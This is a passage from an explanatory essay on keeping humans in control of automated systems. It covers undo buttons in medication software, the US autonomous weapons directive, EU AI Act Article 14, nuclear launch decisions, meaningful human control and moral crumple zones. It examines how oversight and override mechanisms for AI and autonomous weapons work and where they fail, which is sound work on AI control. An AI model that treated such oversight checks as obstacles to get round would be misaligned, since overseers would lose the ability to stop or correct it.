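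An undo button gives people time to correct a machine after it has acted. You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, had 53 people try a system that recognizes pills and records when someone takes them. One version asked for confirmation before recording anything, another recorded automatically but offered an undo button, and a third was fully automatic with no undo button. People rated the fully automatic version lower for trust, transparency and satisfaction, and generally preferred automation that saved effort but let them correct it. The study measured people's opinions, not how many errors they caught. It also tested an action that is easy to undo, recording a pill, whereas nobody can undo swallowing the wrong one. You and Zhou therefore recommend explicit confirmation for rare decisions with serious consequences and an undo button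 for routine ones.

A holding action can be possible at one moment and impossible the next. The software that destroys rockets can also hold a launch automatically while the rocket is on the pad, which gives people time to investigate. After liftoff the rocket can't stop, so the software has to let it continue or destroy it.

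## What do laws and policies require of the human decision?

Few laws or policies require a person to approve each action a machine takes. Most require that someone be able to stop the machine, or that people exercise judgment somewhere in designing and using it. Authorizing the machine's actions in advance can meet those requirements, even if the machine then acts faster than a person can respond.

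| Instrument | Must a person approve each case? | Must a person be able to stop the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive, semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, by selecting the target or group of targets | Operators need a way to switch functions off |
| US weapons directive, autonomous weapons | No | The same, and some must let an operator end an engagement |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | No | Yes, where appropriate and proportionate |
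| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people must confirm a match, with exceptions | Yes, where appropriate and proportionate |
| US-China nuclear statement of 2024 | Yes, for the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not addressed |

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The central rule of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The wording is deliberately vague. A 2016 US statement to the United Nations, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, explained that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

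The directive's definitions are more precise. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator decides whether to attack by selecting the target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. The machine may then carry out the attack by tracking the target, deciding when to fire and steering toward it. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. The directive allows such weapons, but three senior officials must approve each one before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

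Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official claims the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version didn't require a "human in the loop" or use the phrase. The 2023 version doesn't use it either.

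Even an operator's choice of target can go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. If the drones do, software has to decide which tanks belonged to the original group, which is much closer to choosing targets than to carrying out a person's choice.

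The directive requires weapons, including autonomous ones, to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover the automatic responses to network intruders described earlier.

### Defenses against fast or massed attacks

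The main exemption from the senior review is for weapons that an operator supervises, that target equipment and not people, and that defend a staffed base or crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Approving each shot is hardest in these attacks because there is too little time or there are too many targets.

The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and its design must still allow appropriate human judgment and let operators end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Stopping in time is hard when a ship's gun fires at a missile two seconds away. The operator can't assess the first shot in time, but can keep the gun from moving on to another target. Supervision at this speed therefore protects much better against repeated mistakes than against the first one.

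The limits of the exemption are sensible. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace or on the open ocean. The exemption mostly covers settings like these, though a base can also be in a crowded city, and an aircraft counts as equipment even when it has a crew.

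The exemption from senior review in U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is for "local defense", so it probably doesn't cover interceptors in orbit that protect a whole country. If the United States wanted Golden Dome, its planned missile defense system, to fire by itself, the program would apparently need the senior review or a waiver.

Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, criticizes the policy for requiring human judgment without a mechanism to guarantee it. If a system finishes acting before anyone can intervene, he argues, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". He wants a check outside the AI model that blocks high-stakes actions unless someone has authorized them, and aborts if authorization doesn't arrive in time. This would work well for a drone about to strike near a hospital, but a ship under missile attack would be hit if its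 defenses aborted, so the check would need to accept authorization given in advance.

### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

The president ordered a revision of the directive in 2026, but there was no sign of a published one by late September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. On September 23, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as current policy and its revision as one of the proposals under debate.

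The administration's memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A person can do that after the machine has acted, so the definition requires something like an override and doesn't require consent beforehand.

Congress may add more detail. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something fails. They would also have to record how they selected targets. The draft still wouldn't require a person to approve each attack. The committee based much of its text on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense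 Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable.

The records could be the most useful part, because without them investigators struggle to tell whether a person had a real chance to prevent a mistake.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023, the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. According to Just Security, the talks had made modest progress by July 2026 but had not met their main goals, partly because states disagree about definitions. The convention also works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

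Many states want a treaty built around "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Forty-two states, not including Australia, backed it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. British doctrine also uses the phrase, but there it means human involvement that suits the context.

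The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". It has argued in the talks that the law of war doesn't require human control as such, and that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to deploy a weapon whose behavior they understand. Russia considers existing law sufficient, and India has opposed a binding treaty as premature. China has supported banning some autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it defined as unacceptable only those that nobody can stop once they start, which would exclude any weapon with a working off switch. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution that encouraged progress toward negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it.

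The two sides may be closer in practice than in wording, because "control over each attack" is also ambiguous. Article 36 originally asked for meaningful control over "individual attacks", but one attack can involve many targets. If a commander sends 20 drones against an airfield for half an hour, that could count as one attack under the commander's control or as 20 attacks that are not. Treaty drafters would have to specify how many targets, how large an area and how long a period a single human decision can cover.

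### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. Its Article 14 sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes software used in hiring, policing and the electricity supply. (Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't directly govern automatic braking.)

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output.

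These duties were due to start in August 2026 but don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

It isn't obvious what Article 14 requires when no person could react in time. Suppose AI software disconnects a failing power line within a tenth of a second to stop a blackout from spreading. Nobody can disregard that output before it takes effect. The more plausible reading is that staff must be able to switch the software off, reconnect the line quickly, and see from its records whether it is disconnecting lines for good reasons. A strict reading would make the software illegal however well it worked, but Article 14 requires abilities such as disregarding an output only "as appropriate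 and proportionate", and it requires oversight during the whole period of use, which needn't mean before each action.

This reading only makes sense if someone can undo the action or prevent the next one, so it offers little protection against a single irreversible mistake. If a system could make such a mistake, the company would have to do more testing and set tight limits before the system is used. The company also needs to work out the "safe state" in advance, because stopping halfway can be dangerous. An insulin pump, for example, can safely stop for a short while but not for a day.

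### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 comes closest to requiring human consent in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The user may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

In the terms of the earlier cost comparison, a second person raises r, the chance of rejecting a false match, and lowers h, the chance of approving a correct one. If each person rejects 60% of false matches and approves 95% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent, then

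chance that at least one rejects a false match = 1 − 0.4² = 84%

chance that both approve a correct match = 0.95² ≈ 90%

Having a second person check a match is a worthwhile tradeoff if a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. But two people who see the same blurry image and the same software suggestion will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the second check less useful. It would help more if the second person didn't know the first one's answer, or had other evidence, such as where the suspect was that day.

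The rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate. A false match can do a lot of harm in these areas.

### Who must control nuclear weapons?

Public commitments to have a human decide whether to act are clearest for nuclear weapons, but they differ in how much of the process they cover. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't mention warning systems or war planning.

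In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. "Informing" seems to include judging whether an attack is under way. Under the promise, AI could still help with that work, for example by analyzing satellite data, as long as a person takes part.

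The Senate committee's draft is narrower. It would ban autonomy and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft leaves out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

The earlier stages matter because a leader who has perhaps ten minutes to respond to a reported attack has little chance to check the report. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov made his judgment at the warning stage, before any leader had to decide. A rule that covers only the final order would allow a country to replace Petrov with software. Planning also matters because the people or programs that prepare a president's options determine what the president can choose from.

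The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that served partly to authorize nuclear retaliation in advance. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication with the leadership failed, a crew in a bunker could launch a retaliatory strike. This would satisfy a policy that requires only that a human give the final order, but the crew would know little beyond the sensor readings.

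### What makes human control meaningful?

Liu and Xu observe that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition. The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

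Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system's behavior must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

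Neither condition requires a person to be present when the machine acts, so an advance authorization can meet both. For example, the software that destroys off-course rockets meets both conditions. Its rules serve the officials' purpose of protecting people on the ground, and named officials set them knowing what the rules do.

An authorization can also fail at tracking or tracing. Older settings for implanted defibrillators often treated fast heart rhythms that would have ended on their own, so they didn't track the doctor's reason for treating, which was to help patients who wouldn't recover without treatment. Tracking can weaken over time, as when a defense stays in automatic mode after the danger that justified it has passed. Tracing fails when the person who signs an authorization has never seen the system's error rates and couldn't explain what it will do.

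A person who approves every action can also fail both conditions. In 2003, Patriot crews approved or enabled fire based on a wrong label they couldn't check. Their system wasn't tracking the facts, and the crews weren't in a position to understand that.

The account has weaknesses as a legal standard. It doesn't specify how well a system has to track reasons, or whose reasons count when a commander, an engineer and a nearby civilian would want different things. An organization can also easily meet the requirement of tracing to "at least one" person on paper, by giving someone a training course and a title. But checking the two conditions is more informative than checking whether a human was in the loop, because it means examining what the system responds to and what the responsible person knew.

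### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame for something they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators then made the serious mistake of reducing the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the plant's designers had given them misleading information.

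Approval steps make it easy to create a moral crumple zone. A company can ask a user to approve hundreds of obscure commands and then cite the user's approval when one of them deletes a database. The record would show consent, although only 13.6% of people in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command.

### Is a named approver still necessary?

The main argument for a named approver is that nobody can discipline or question a machine, and large organizations tend to spread responsibility so widely that no one is accountable. People who know their names will be on a decision, as soldiers and doctors already do, have a reason to ask hard questions first.

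Ramos's experience in Afghanistan in 2009 is an example. Twenty hours into a firefight, he authorized his soldiers to engage what they believed was the enemy. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He had radio intercepts, reports from his snipers and confirmation from a machine-gun team, and they all agreed. He could have asked for more information or held fire, and he could explain afterward why he didn't. His taking responsibility was therefore meaningful, even though he had acted reasonably on what he knew.

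Suppose an operator has two seconds to approve a shot at an object that the screen labels as a missile, and can't question the label or call anyone. If the label is wrong and the shot kills a friendly pilot, blaming the operator would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. Naming the operator in advance as the person responsible wouldn't improve the decision, because fear of punishment wouldn't give them the information they lack. That fear might make them reject more shots at real threats, or approve every shot if that is safer for their career.

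An operator with two seconds to decide can still be responsible for some things. Firing when the screen plainly marks the object as friendly would be negligent, since two seconds is enough to notice the label. Leaving the console or switching off an alarm would also be negligent. But the operator can't be responsible for whether the label was right, because two seconds is too short to check it.

The argument for making a named person responsible still holds, but it applies better to somebody who had time to think. That could be the commander who chose automatic mode, the official who set the firing criteria, or the person who accepted a design that gives operators two seconds. Each of them could have asked how often the software mislabels aircraft. The directive already requires named officials to approve some weapons before development and fielding, but it exempts weapons for time-critical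 defense from that review, and those are the weapons whose operators are least able to take responsibility. The Pentagon could keep the exemption and still require one person to sign for the firing criteria each time a unit deploys such a weapon.

Sometimes the relevant period is longer than the last two seconds. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but didn't alert its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, until the last fifth of a second, too late for anyone to respond. But Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. They also faulted Uber for weak safety management and for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Prosecutors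 decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It was fair to hold the driver responsible for the minutes spent not watching the road, but Uber had more time than that to recognize that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to act.
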